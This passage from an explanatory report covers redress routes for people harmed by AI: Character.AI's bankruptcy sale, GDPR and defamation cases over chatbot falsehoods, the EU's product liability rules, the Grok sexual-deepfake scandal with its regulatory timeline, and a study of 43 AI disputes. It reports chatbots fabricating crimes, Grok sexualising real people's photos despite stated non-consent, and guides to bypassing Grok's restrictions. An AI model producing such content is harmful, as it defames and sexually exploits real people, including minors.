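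Character.AI had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) lists winning bids of just over $32 million for the platform and $20 million from Disney, mostly for a licence to Character.AI's technology. The proceeds may not be enough to pay everyone, because the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August and nobody knows what the undecided lawsuits are worth.

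Claimants can't simply pursue the buyer. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) describes a sale "free and clear" of claims, which bankruptcy law allows. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, also wants the court to find it not liable for "any user interactions" from before the sale closes. Families can still sue Google and the founders, whom the company's bankruptcy does not automatically protect. The company's insurance may also cover some claims.

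The voluntary safety changes are also at risk. The states warned the court that a buyer could reverse the limits on under-18s at any time. They asked for nine conditions on any sale, including better age checks and the removal of characters that pose as doctors or therapists. An early version of the sale contract contained none of these conditions, according to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026). The version the buyer signed also contains no commitment to safety rules after the sale closes.

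Forty-two attorneys general then objected to the sale of users' private chats. They argue that nothing in the deal limits what the buyer could do with the data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). The company replies that no under-18 accounts will transfer and that the buyer is committed to its safety standards. But the states believe the company misclassified many minors as adults, and those accounts could still transfer. The judge is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December 2026 and could attach conditions.

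A buyer would have found the limits on under-18s much harder to remove if the company had accepted them in a court order that bound its successors. Claimants who care about the product should therefore ask for such an order as part of any settlement. The company did make one large change to its models before the bankruptcy. To save money, it began adapting freely available models instead of developing its own.

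### Data protection complaints about false statements

People in Europe can use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, when a chatbot makes false claims about them, because it requires personal data to be accurate. They first ask the company to correct or erase the data, and it normally has a month to reply. They can also complain to their national data protection authority for free, without a lawyer. They can take the authority to court if it doesn't update them within three months, and they can also challenge its decision. This makes the right to complain much stronger under the GDPR than under the AI Act.

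Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year prison sentence, along with true details such as his home town. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on his behalf. Noyb asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the output and adjust the model.

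By then ChatGPT could search the web and had stopped repeating the story about Holmen. noyb argued that the false information might still be inside the model. More than 20 months after the complaint, the authority does not appear to have published a decision.

European regulators have disagreed about whether a model contains personal data. Hamburg's authority argued in 2024 that a language model stores only statistical relationships between fragments of words, so people have rights over its outputs but not over the model. Later that year, the board of EU data protection authorities said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators must judge each case. If Hamburg is right, a complaint like Holmen's can lead to a filter on the model's outputs but not to retraining.

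The fastest result came from the Italian authority's order of March 2023, which led OpenAI to block ChatGPT in Italy. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way to request the deletion of false information. It said correcting such information was technically impossible at the time. The order improved the service for everyone in the country, but there is no sign that it led OpenAI to retrain the model.

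### Defamation suits

The US has no general equivalent of the GDPR, so people there usually sue for defamation. Only the person or organisation a statement is about can sue over it.

| Case | False claim | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Walters, a radio host, v. OpenAI | He had embezzled from a gun rights group | 23 months | OpenAI won |
| Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, v. Microsoft | He had another man's conviction for seditious conspiracy | 15 months | The court sent the case to private arbitration |
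| Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, v. Meta | He had taken part in the 2021 Capitol riot | 3 months | Settlement; he became an adviser to Meta on AI bias |

Walters lost partly because the journalist who received the false answer had seen OpenAI's warnings about errors and soon found that the answer was wrong. The judge also found that Walters had not shown negligence and had suffered no damage. The organiser has a better case on most of these points, because strangers who saw the screenshots believe she is a criminal. A dated letter to the social network and the developer would also help her prove fault if the chatbot repeats the claim.

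Starbuck's result came fastest and went furthest towards changing the model, but it is a poor guide to what ordinary claimants can expect. He had already pressured several large companies into dropping diversity programmes, and Meta had political reasons to settle with him.

European courts can be quicker. In September 2025 a court in Hamburg issued an interim injunction prohibiting xAI from spreading its chatbot Grok's false claim that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. If the chatbot in the imaginary case names one of the charities, that charity could ask for a similar injunction.

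A company that has to stop its model from making a particular statement will usually filter the model's output. ChatGPT falsely said that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had been convicted over bribery that he had actually exposed. He threatened to sue in 2023 but later dropped the matter. By late 2024, ChatGPT broke off whenever an answer would have included his name. This blocked the false claim, but it also prevented ChatGPT from telling users that he had exposed the bribery.

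### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products even if they were not careless. It covers software and AI systems, whether people install them or use them online. Under the 1985 directive it replaces, it was unclear whether software was a product. The new directive also covers components, so a model's developer can be liable alongside the company that built a chatbot that uses the model.

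A claim would typically go like this:

1. The injured person presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible.
2. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
3. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
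4. If proof is still excessively difficult because the technology is so complex, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.
5. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

These rules address the biggest obstacle for people harmed by AI, which is that the company holds the evidence. The presumption about safety requirements will be less useful until the AI Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems apply.

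The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss do not qualify by themselves, so a rejected job applicant can't use it, and the organiser can't use it for the damage to her reputation. She might have a claim if the false conviction caused her to develop diagnosed depression.

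The family of a teenager who died after using a companion chatbot has a much stronger case. The company's obvious defence is that the chatbot's words are information, which is not a product according to the directive's recitals. The family will argue that the defect lies in the design, much as Garcia did. EU courts have not yet decided this question.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, including some discrimination claims. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. National law still governs those claims, so a victim's chances of success depend partly on where she lives.

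### When the chatbot insults a group and names nobody

If the chatbot never mentions the organiser and only claims that most members of her community live off crime, she has almost no claim in defamation. A statement about a large group, such as a community of hundreds of thousands of people, generally does not defame any particular member. Courts make exceptions for groups so small that readers would take the statement to mean each member, which might cover a claim that "the community's two charities" are fronts for fraud.

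The GDPR has a similar limit because it protects only information about identifiable people. The Product Liability Directive requires a claimant to have an injury it covers, and a community member who became ill after reading the chatbot's claims would struggle to prove that the chatbot caused the illness.

Consumer protection agencies don't need a named victim to bring a case. If the social network advertised its chatbot as accurate or respectful, a state attorney general could argue that the advertising was deceptive. The repeated tests that would support a flaw report to the developer could also show how far the chatbot falls short of the network's promises. But the network might respond by changing only its advertising, and a US court would be reluctant to ban opinions about a minority, however demeaning.

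The organiser's own defamation claim may therefore give the community its best chance of securing changes if the chatbot does name her. A court would probably limit its order to the statement about her, but a settlement can include any terms both sides accept. She could ask the network to test its chatbot regularly for false claims about her community, publish the results and agree to a court order that would bind anyone who later buys the product.

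## The Grok image scandal traced through each channel

In January 2026 the AI company xAI restricted its chatbot Grok, about two weeks after reports spread that people were using it to undress women and children in photographs. Eleven months later, neither the European Commission nor Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, has decided whether anyone broke the law. Victims and officials took much the same complaint to almost every kind of formal channel, so we can use the case to compare the channels directly.

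### What Grok produced

xAI is Grok's developer, and the social network X offers the chatbot to its users. Both belong to Elon Musk's SpaceX group. Under a photo on X, a user could write a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok's account would publicly reply with the altered picture. Users also asked for transparent clothing, sexual poses and sometimes blood and bruises. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* (2026) lists women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors among the people depicted, and notes that users worked from ordinary photos posted online.

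Journalists first reported such requests in May 2025. The practice became a craze at the end of December, and major news outlets covered it in the first days of January.

Grok's own website and app produced more graphic material. The Paris non-profit AI Forensics examined 800 images and videos recovered from them and judged that almost 10% showed photorealistic, very young people in sexual activities. The sample was not random, so it can't show how common such material was.

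### How researchers estimated the number of images

Outsiders had to estimate the totals from what Grok posted on X. On 2 January, Reuters counted 102 attempts in ten minutes to get Grok to put women in bikinis. The researcher Genevieve Oh then tracked Grok's account for 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. She calculated that it was producing 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour, 84 times as many as five leading deepfake sites combined.

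The best-known figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days. From this, it estimated that about three million of the total were sexualised, including 23,000 that appeared to depict children.

The estimate for children is based on only about 100 images in the sample. With sampling error alone, the true number could be from roughly 18,500 to 27,500, and judging age from a picture adds an error that is harder to measure. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That claim is too strong because the figure is a central estimate, not a minimum, and a sexualised picture of a child does not always meet the legal definition of abuse material.

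At Oh's hourly rate, Grok would have produced about 1.8 million images over 11 days, well below the CCDH's three million. The two counts covered different days and may have defined "sexualised" differently. The CCDH also did not examine users' prompts, so its total includes pictures of people who don't exist. Nobody knows how many real people Grok undressed, but even the lower estimate suggests the number is very large.

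### The first ten months

Days in this table count from 31 December 2025, when press coverage of the craze was beginning. The first report came about eight months earlier, in May 2025.

| Day | Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 January | French ministers report Grok's images to prosecutors |
| 5 | 5 January | Ofcom contacts X |
| 8 | 8 January | The European Commission orders X to keep its records on Grok |
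| 9 | 9 January | Grok's public image replies become available only to paying users |
| 10 | 10 January | Indonesia blocks Grok, and Malaysia follows the next day |
| 12 | 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 | 14 January | California's attorney general opens an investigation; X announces that Grok will no longer edit real people into revealing clothes |
| 15 | 15 January | Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sues xAI |
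| 16 | 16 January | The Philippines blocks Grok |
| 23 | 23 January | 35 US state attorneys general call on xAI to stop the images |
| 26 | 26 January | The Commission opens formal proceedings |
| 34 | 3 February | The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) opens investigations; French police search X's Paris offices |
| 48 | 17 February | Ireland's Data Protection Commission announces an investigation |
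| 75 | 16 March | Three teenagers from Tennessee sue xAI |
| 78 | 19 March | By now, the image tool on Grok's website and app is also for paying users only |
| 84 | 25 March | The city of Baltimore sues xAI under consumer protection law |
| 154 | 3 June | The British MP Jess Asato sues over fake images of her |
| 162 | 11 June | Canada's privacy commissioner finds that Grok broke privacy law |
| 287 | 14 October | Ofcom narrows its investigation |

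Users could flag the images to X from the start, but X does not appear to have published how many did or how quickly it responded. As a rough indication, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still publicly available on X on 15 January. Some of the others may have disappeared because users deleted them, not because X acted on a report.

The incident databases could record the scandal only after the press had reported it. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) gives "widespread reports" as the reason for opening the case and does not mention a database.

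### What came before each restriction

The companies made the January changes before any regulator had reached a finding. By 9 January, when Grok's public replies went behind a paywall, Ofcom had contacted X, the Commission had ordered it to preserve its records, and Britain's prime minister had raised the possibility of banning the platform.

The change of 14 January went further. It came two days after Ofcom opened its case and on the same day that California announced an investigation, when two countries were already blocking the chatbot. The law firm CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* attributes the change to "mounting pressure" from these inquiries. That is plausible, but so much happened in the same fortnight that the dates can't show which event mattered most, and X might have acted on the press coverage alone.

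The blocks give better evidence that outside pressure caused changes, because governments lifted them in return for concessions. The Philippines restored access after five days, once xAI had committed to removing specific tools. Malaysia did so after 12 days, when X had announced additional safety measures, though it may have accepted changes that X had already made for everyone. Indonesia waited until 1 February. A block requires no finding that the company broke the law, and the company loses users from the first day. But a block also takes the service away from people who did nothing wrong, and a developer might choose to leave a small country instead of making changes.

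The paywall on Grok's website and app came within days of the Tennessee teenagers' lawsuit. But charging for a popular feature also brings in money, so the lawsuit may have had nothing to do with it.

Ofcom can document the cause of one other change, X's fix to a fault in its age checks. The fault let account holders who had not proved their age reach some pornography on X, and X fixed it immediately after Ofcom raised it. Ofcom notes that the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had led to the investigation.

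All the restrictions on Grok limited who could use a feature or which requests the chatbot would accept. xAI does not appear to have announced retraining the model.

### Whether the restrictions worked

After the first restriction on 9 January, non-paying users could no longer get an image by replying to Grok's account, but they could still use X's "Edit image" button or Grok's own website and app.

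Reuters ran the most careful public test of the second restriction. Nine of its reporters uploaded fully clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked Grok to sexualise them. Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts (82%) just after the 14 January announcement and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January, a drop that could be due to chance. It complied even when users told it that the person had not consented. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), The News International's report on Ofcom's case, repeats this finding. Chatbots from Google, Meta and OpenAI refused the same kinds of request.

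Reuters also noted that Grok's public account was no longer producing the earlier flood of images, so the restrictions seem to have worked best in public. This helped the women depicted, because far fewer strangers would come across a fake image of them, but a user with a grudge could still make one in private and post it elsewhere.

In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and a US politician on Grok's website. According to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), guides to bypassing the restrictions were also circulating openly. Some of the images may date from before January, so they are better evidence that xAI failed to remove old images than that Grok was still making new ones.

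Ofcom has done its own testing. It announced a "behavioural audit" of X and Grok for February and March, in which its researchers would use accounts and devices controlled by Ofcom (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). It does not appear to have published its findings on intimate images. The results could be more informative than a journalist's because Ofcom can compel X to hand over internal records and compare them with what its researchers saw.

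### How X and xAI defend themselves

X mainly argues that users are responsible. A spokesperson said that anyone who prompts Grok to make illegal content will face the same consequences as someone who uploads it. Musk added that Grok creates images only on request and that the company fixes any loophole users find. On 14 January he wrote that he was aware of "literally zero" naked images of minors generated by Grok. He had earlier accused the British government of looking for an excuse for censorship.

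Users chose to make these images, and in many countries they can be prosecuted for it. By March, Irish police had 244 open investigations into images from Grok, about half of them involving suspected child abuse material. But users' choices don't explain why Grok carried out requests that its competitors refused, or why its own account published the results. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025. If that is right, the company had done little to prepare for a misuse that journalists had described in May.

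Musk's statement about minors was also narrower than it sounds, because most of the disputed pictures of children showed them in bikinis or transparent clothes, not naked. A week earlier, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse material, had reported that users of a dark web forum claimed to have made criminal images of girls with Grok.

X defended the paywall by arguing that paying customers are easier to identify and hold to account. This may deter some of them, but X can hold them to account only after they have made the image, and the paywall earns the company money from the feature that caused the harm.

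### Where each case stood in early December 2026

| Channel | Status |
|---|---|
| European Commission, Digital Services Act | Open, no decision |
| Ofcom, Online Safety Act | Open, no provisional finding |
| UK ICO and Irish Data Protection Commission | No outcome announced |
| Canada's privacy commissioner | Found a breach of privacy law |
| Paris prosecutors | Criminal investigation, no outcome announced |
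| California's attorney general | No outcome announced |
| Blocks in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines | Lifted by 1 February |
| Women's proposed class action in California | Continuing |
| Suits by St. Clair, the Tennessee teenagers, Baltimore and Asato | No judgment or settlement announced |

None of these regulators appears to have fined X or xAI over the images. Canada's commissioner reached a finding in about five months, but he can't impose fines under the country's main privacy law for businesses. The law lets him recommend changes and go to court.

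The Commission is examining whether X assessed the risks of adding Grok to its platform. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU*, this includes whether X sent the Commission a risk report before introducing Grok's functions. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that X should have included Grok because each version is either part of X or a related system, though X might argue that Grok is a separate service. If the Commission rejects her reading, other platforms could also leave their chatbots out of their risk reports.

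People in the EU can still complain to their national regulator about a breach of the Digital Services Act, as IT-Online notes. But PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* explains that once the Commission opens formal proceedings, national regulators can no longer enforce the Act over the same suspected breaches. A new complaint about Grok's images can therefore add evidence to the Commission's case but is unlikely to start another one.

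British law treats X and the standalone Grok service differently. Ofcom (2026) said in February that the Online Safety Act generally covers a chatbot's images only if users can share them with other users or the chatbot searches the internet to make them. Ofcom can therefore investigate how the images spread on X, but not how the standalone Grok service creates illegal ones. It can check whether that service keeps children away from pornography, but age checks would not help a woman whose photo an adult has uploaded. The ICO's investigation covers how xAI developed Grok as well as how the companies used it, so it seems the British investigation most likely to address the model itself.

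### What the lawsuits have decided so far

The US courts have mostly ruled on preliminary questions. xAI wanted the women in the proposed class action to reveal their identities, but a judge found their fear of retaliation reasonable and let them use pseudonyms (Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). That ruling matters to victims beyond this case, since many would drop a claim that attached their name to the images. In late September the court also declined to pause the suit or move it to Texas (Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*).

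The suits could still be expensive. Clubic reports that SpaceX, in a filing for its stock market listing, put the legal risks linked to Grok at more than €460 million. That is far more than a few more safety engineers would cost, and investors can see the figure, so it may influence the company before any verdict.

xAI has also gone to court itself. Since 1 August, Minnesota has banned services that let users generate sexualised images of people without consent, with fines of up to $500,000, as TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026) reports. xAI asked a federal judge to block the law and had the US Justice Department's support. The judge refused, noting that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing such images (Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*). The EU's ban on nudification systems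 followed in December. With these rules in force, a future victim may have a simpler case than the women who are suing now.

### The separate €120 million fine

The Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act on 5 December 2025, several weeks before the Grok craze. BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026) lists three reasons for the fine, none of which concerns Grok's images: the misleading design of X's blue checkmark, its lack of transparency and its failure to give researchers access to public data.

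X appealed in February 2026, and the appeal continues. In July the Commission accepted X's plan to correct the violations. X has six months to carry out the plan under an independent audit. In September the US Justice Department applied to support the appeal, according to Cook and Chan (2026) in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*.

### Why the investigations take so long

Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said in January that victims would not accept any delay (Roch Valley Radio's *Ofcom investigating X*). Ofcom replied in February that investigations typically take months, because it has to gather evidence, send the company provisional findings and consider its response before making a final decision. It argues that a fair process makes a decision "stick".

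The €120 million fine supports that argument, because X is contesting even a fairly technical decision with the US government's help. A rushed fine over Grok could fail in court and leave victims with nothing. Ofcom could fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, which also gives X a strong reason to look for procedural mistakes.

But a fair process for deciding on a fine doesn't require victims to wait for protection. Ofcom can ask a court to block a site during an investigation, though it needs almost as much evidence as for a final order. Griffiths (2026), who runs Ofcom's online safety work, acknowledged in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, that this process does not allow "particularly speedy action". He suggested that Parliament consider letting Ofcom order urgent interim measures itself. With that power, Ofcom could have told X in January to switch off photo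 editing until the company proved that its safeguards worked. The Commission can already order interim measures under the Digital Services Act, but it does not appear to have done so over Grok.

Judging by the Commission's other cases, a decision on Grok could take years. The Commission took two years to fine X over the blue checkmark, and at that pace it would decide the Grok case in January 2028. On 3 December 2026, it announced preliminary findings against Meta over scam adverts, in proceedings opened in April 2024 (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026)). The order to preserve records on Grok runs only until the end of 2026, according to Brussels Signal's *EC opens formal investigation into Musk's Grok after sexualised pics go viral* (2026), so the Commission may need to extend it within weeks.

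### Why other victims should expect less

Few people harmed by a model's outputs could get this much attention. The people harmed by the Grok images had several advantages that the rejected job applicant lacks. Newspapers around the world covered the images, and anyone could see the evidence on X. Many of the women could recognise themselves, so it was clear who had been harmed. The worst pictures were also plainly illegal in many countries.

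An earlier Grok incident is closer to the organiser's situation. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X. xAI deleted posts and changed the chatbot's instructions within days, after a public outcry and without an order from any regulator. The Commission sent a request for information about Grok, including questions about the antisemitic posts, on 19 September, about ten weeks later. It does not appear to have opened separate proceedings over the posts.

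The organiser might get faster results from Ofcom's work on hate speech if she lived in Britain. In May 2026, separately from the Grok investigation, X promised Ofcom that it would review reports of illegal hate and terrorist content more quickly (Figueiredo (2026), in *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says*). By October X had met the agreed targets for review times, but Ofcom was still concerned about how it handled such content. A similar promise from the social network in the imaginary case could get the screenshots reviewed sooner if the insults were illegal, but it would not change the chatbot.

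## What studies across many cases and countries show

Public pressure alone has sometimes led an organisation to withdraw an AI system within days, but mostly when the organisation could easily do without it. When the organisation had much to lose from a change, people have usually needed a law and a body able to enforce it. The effects of public and legal pressure cannot be separated in the Grok case, because journalists, regulators and governments all acted within the same fortnight. Comparing many disputes makes this a little easier, since some involved much less legal pressure than others.

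### How the 43 disputes were chosen

Pi and colleagues looked for disputes in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable organisation. They searched the AI Incident Database for words such as "petition", "lawsuit" and "strike", which returned 296 results, and added cases from the press and two earlier academic studies. Removing duplicates left 87 candidates. They kept 43 of these and excluded the rest, such as manifestos and general online discussions, because they lacked such demands. One researcher coded every case and two others each checked half. The researchers disagreed about 12 cases, mostly because the checker had found more evidence, and settled these by discussion.

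The team stopped adding cases once new ones no longer revealed new themes. This is a good way to learn what kinds of things happen in disputes, but not how often. The team also drew some of its cases from the study of 962 incidents, so similar conclusions in the two studies are not independent confirmation.

The challengers in these disputes were people directly affected, public-interest groups, groups of workers or professionals, and regulators. Affected people usually complain or sue after a harm, whereas the groups often act earlier or on behalf of many people. Counting regulators as challengers is questionable, because a regulator that can fine a company has much more power than the organiser in the imaginary case. Regulators are among the challengers in 12 of the 43 disputes, which makes it harder to separate community pressure from legal power.

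### Six ways organisations resist

| Response | Example | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions | A tribunal ordered the airline to compensate the passenger whom the chatbot had misled |
| Deny or play down the harm | The robotaxi company Cruise left out of its first reports that a car had dragged a pedestrian 20 feet | California suspended its permit |
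| Restrict who can complain, or where | Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition, argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to a New York company | A court rejected the argument |
| Defend the system | Detroit's police chief blamed a wrongful arrest on "poor investigative work", not on facial recognition | The case contributed to changes in police policy |
| Keep the system secret | Houston's school district called its formula for rating teachers a trade secret | The district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not challenge |
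| Concede a little, or delay | Amazon appealed against a €32 million French fine for intrusive monitoring of warehouse staff | It continued the monitoring during the appeal |

Several of these defences failed, but Pi and colleagues point out that even a failed defence makes the people complaining spend time and money proving the harm.

The organiser should expect the social network to blame the model's developer, much as Workday blamed the employers that use its software. Pi and colleagues advise challengers to work out early which companies supplied what and, if they can afford it, to pursue several at once. That is sensible, but secret commercial contracts may prevent the organiser from finding out who supplied what.

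### What the disputes achieved

Pi and colleagues sort outcomes into four levels. The counts below come from their table of cases, and one dispute can count at several of the first three levels.

| Level of outcome | Disputes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Individual: money, or a decision reversed | 7 | Air Canada compensated the passenger |
| System: repair or withdrawal | 21 | The UK dropped an algorithm for grading school-leavers |
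| Structural: a change in law, policy or how a service operates | 15 | Germany's Constitutional Court struck down the legal basis for a police data system in Hesse |
| Minimal or unresolved, with no result at the other levels | 13 | A 30-day hunger strike against Anthropic led to no reported dialogue |

These are not success rates, because the study covers only disputes that left a public record.

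The 21 system-level outcomes are only somewhat encouraging for people who want a model changed, because 16 were withdrawals and only five were repairs. At least 16 of the 43 disputes concerned tools used by public authorities, often formulas built for a single task. Only about a dozen concerned chatbots, deepfakes or generative AI more broadly. A government can drop a scoring formula and return the decisions to its staff, but it would be much harder for a developer to withdraw a model that many other businesses have built into their products. None of the 16 withdrawals involved such a model.

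The Air Canada case may be a better guide for the organiser. A passenger brought a small claim to a Canadian tribunal in 2023 over a refund the airline's chatbot had wrongly promised, and won in 2024. The tribunal ordered only compensation, but the claim also led the airline to update the chatbot to prevent similar mistakes, which could protect other customers.

### Four quick withdrawals

In December 2020, doctors at Stanford's hospital protested against an algorithm that decided who would get the first Covid-19 vaccines. It had left out most of the junior doctors who treated patients. Stanford apologised, and within days people were deciding the vaccination order instead.

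In August 2020, the UK's exam regulator used an algorithm to set grades for A-levels, the exams that largely determine university places. The algorithm lowered nearly 40% of grades and affected state schools most. After protests and legal threats, the government reversed the decision within days and used teachers' assessments instead.

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US non-profit, replaced its human helpline with a chatbot called Tessa in May 2023. Tessa gave people with eating disorders tips on losing weight. When a user reported this, a NEDA vice-president accused them of making it up. NEDA suspended the chatbot in June, after others had confirmed the problem.

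The South Korean company Scatter Lab suspended its chatbot Lee-Luda in January 2021, within weeks of a public outcry. Lee-Luda had produced hate speech, and the company had built it with people's private data from a dating app. Scatter Lab released a new version in 2022. Of the four cases, this one is closest to the imaginary case, because the chatbot's own words demeaned groups of people.

Three of the five factors that Pi and colleagues identify help explain these results: the harm was obvious and easy to trace to one organisation, many people were complaining publicly, and the organisation had a cheap alternative. In NEDA's case, the alternative was cheap for the organisation but may have left callers with neither a person nor a chatbot, because NEDA had already dismissed its helpline staff.

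Disputes that end quickly do not always succeed. The study lists 13 disputes that ended in the calendar year they began. Two of these, the hunger strike and a 2023 open letter that asked developers to pause work on their most advanced models for six months, did not achieve a pause.

### Fourteen years in Idaho

The other two factors are how challengers frame the problem and whether anyone can enforce a decision. Both mattered in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a case about a formula Idaho used to set people's care budgets under Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

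In 2012 the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, sued Idaho over the formula. The state refused to reveal how the formula worked, calling it a trade secret. The plaintiffs argued that the state had violated their right to due process, because nobody can meaningfully challenge a cut without knowing the reason for it. This let them challenge the secrecy without first proving what was wrong with the calculation.

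The plaintiffs won a settlement in 2017 that required Idaho to replace the formula and improve appeals. But the state kept failing to meet its obligations, and in March 2025 a court found the health department in contempt and appointed an official to oversee its compliance. The work was still unfinished in 2026, fourteen years after the lawsuit began.

Pi and colleagues conclude that challengers should treat implementation as a separate stage and plan to keep up the pressure after they win. The SafeRent and Meta settlements support this advice, since both set specific requirements for the company. Meta's settlement also included an outside reviewer, while Idaho's health department apparently had none until the contempt ruling.

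The organiser could not use the plaintiffs' main argument in the United States. The constitutional right to due process protects people against the government, so it would not help her get an explanation from a private social network.

### Anthropic paid and Clearview mostly did not

Authors sued Anthropic for training its models on their books without permission. In June 2025 a judge ruled that the company could lawfully train on books it had bought, but that its use of pirated copies, of which it had about seven million, was not fair use. Anthropic settled within months, agreeing to pay at least $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, and to destroy its datasets of pirated books.

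Under the settlement terms that Pi and colleagues list, authors received money and a change in the data Anthropic keeps, but the terms do not require Anthropic to retrain a model or change its models' outputs. They release the company only from claims about its past conduct, so authors can still sue over what its models produce.

Clearview AI built its facial recognition service from photographs collected online without people's consent. Between 2022 and 2024, data protection authorities in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands fined it a total of €95.7 million. Clearview has largely avoided paying. It argues that European law does not apply because it has no office or clients in the EU. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company's executives, who may find it harder than the company to ignore European authorities.

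Both disputes involved well-documented harm and organised challengers, and Pi and colleagues attribute the different results to enforcement. Their explanation is convincing, but the kind of law also mattered. US copyright law allows damages for each work without proof of financial loss, which made millions of pirated books extremely risky for Anthropic. In the 2024 test of X's reporting channels, copyright complaints also succeeded where reports under the platform's own rules failed. No comparable law provides damages for each insult to a minority.

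Clearview's experience in Canada complicates the comparison. The company stopped offering its service there in July 2020 without being fined, a few months after privacy commissioners began investigating. Canada's federal police were a customer, so it had business there that regulators could disrupt. However, withdrawing from Canada did not by itself remove people's photographs from Clearview's database.

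The unpaid fines show why the EU AI Act's maximum penalties are a poor measure of what a regulator can achieve. But Clearview is an unusual target. Most large developers have offices and millions of users in Europe, so they would find it much harder to ignore a fine or an order to leave the market.

### Whether publicity can replace law

Pi and colleagues argue that the five factors cannot substitute for one another, so even a strong coalition cannot replace enforceable law. Their own cases contradict this claim if it is taken literally. Stanford and NEDA withdrew their systems without a recorded order from a court or regulator. The A-level and Lee-Luda cases are weaker counterexamples, because students in the UK threatened legal action and South Korean regulators fined Scatter Lab.

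Two protests by Google employees suggest that a company is more likely to give in to protest when doing so costs it less. In 2018, more than 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and within months Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Since 2021, employees have used similar methods to protest against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud computing contract that Google and Amazon share with the Israeli government. Google has kept that contract, which would have cost it far more to leave and whose terms stop the companies from withdrawing services because of a boycott.

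Publicity therefore seems able to replace law when an organisation loses little by giving up the system. This explanation is hard to test, because it is easy to decide afterwards that a company that gave in had little to lose. It also comes from the same cases it is meant to explain. Still, it fits the evidence from the incident database, where exposure alone seldom got a powerful company to change much.

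Changes without legal force are also easier to undo. US states have warned that a buyer of Character.AI could reverse its voluntary limits on under-18s. But a law may not last either. San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019. A 2024 lawsuit alleged that officers had evaded the ban, and voters loosened the city's oversight of police surveillance the same year.

A coalition can also campaign for new laws where existing ones fall short, as the families in the 2023 New Jersey school deepfake case did. New Jersey made harmful deepfakes a crime in April 2025, and Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act soon afterwards. The process took about a year and a half, so the new laws mainly help later victims.

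In the imaginary case, a public campaign might get the social network to switch off its chatbot, especially if few people use it. The campaign would probably have less effect on the developer, which would have to pay for retraining and might lose little business by refusing.

### Redress rules in 135 countries

The disputes that Pi and colleagues studied come mostly from North America and Europe. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed how governments in 135 countries regulate AI. Local researchers looked for laws, policies, strategies and guidelines on 17 topics, including access to redress and remedy.

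In 58 of the countries studied, or 43%, the researchers found at least one adopted document that covers redress. They also scored each country out of 100, giving higher scores where rules were binding, covered more issues and came with government action.

| Region | Countries with rules or policies on redress | Average redress score |
|---|---|---|
| Northern America (two countries) | 100% | 34 |
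| Europe | 78% | 55 |
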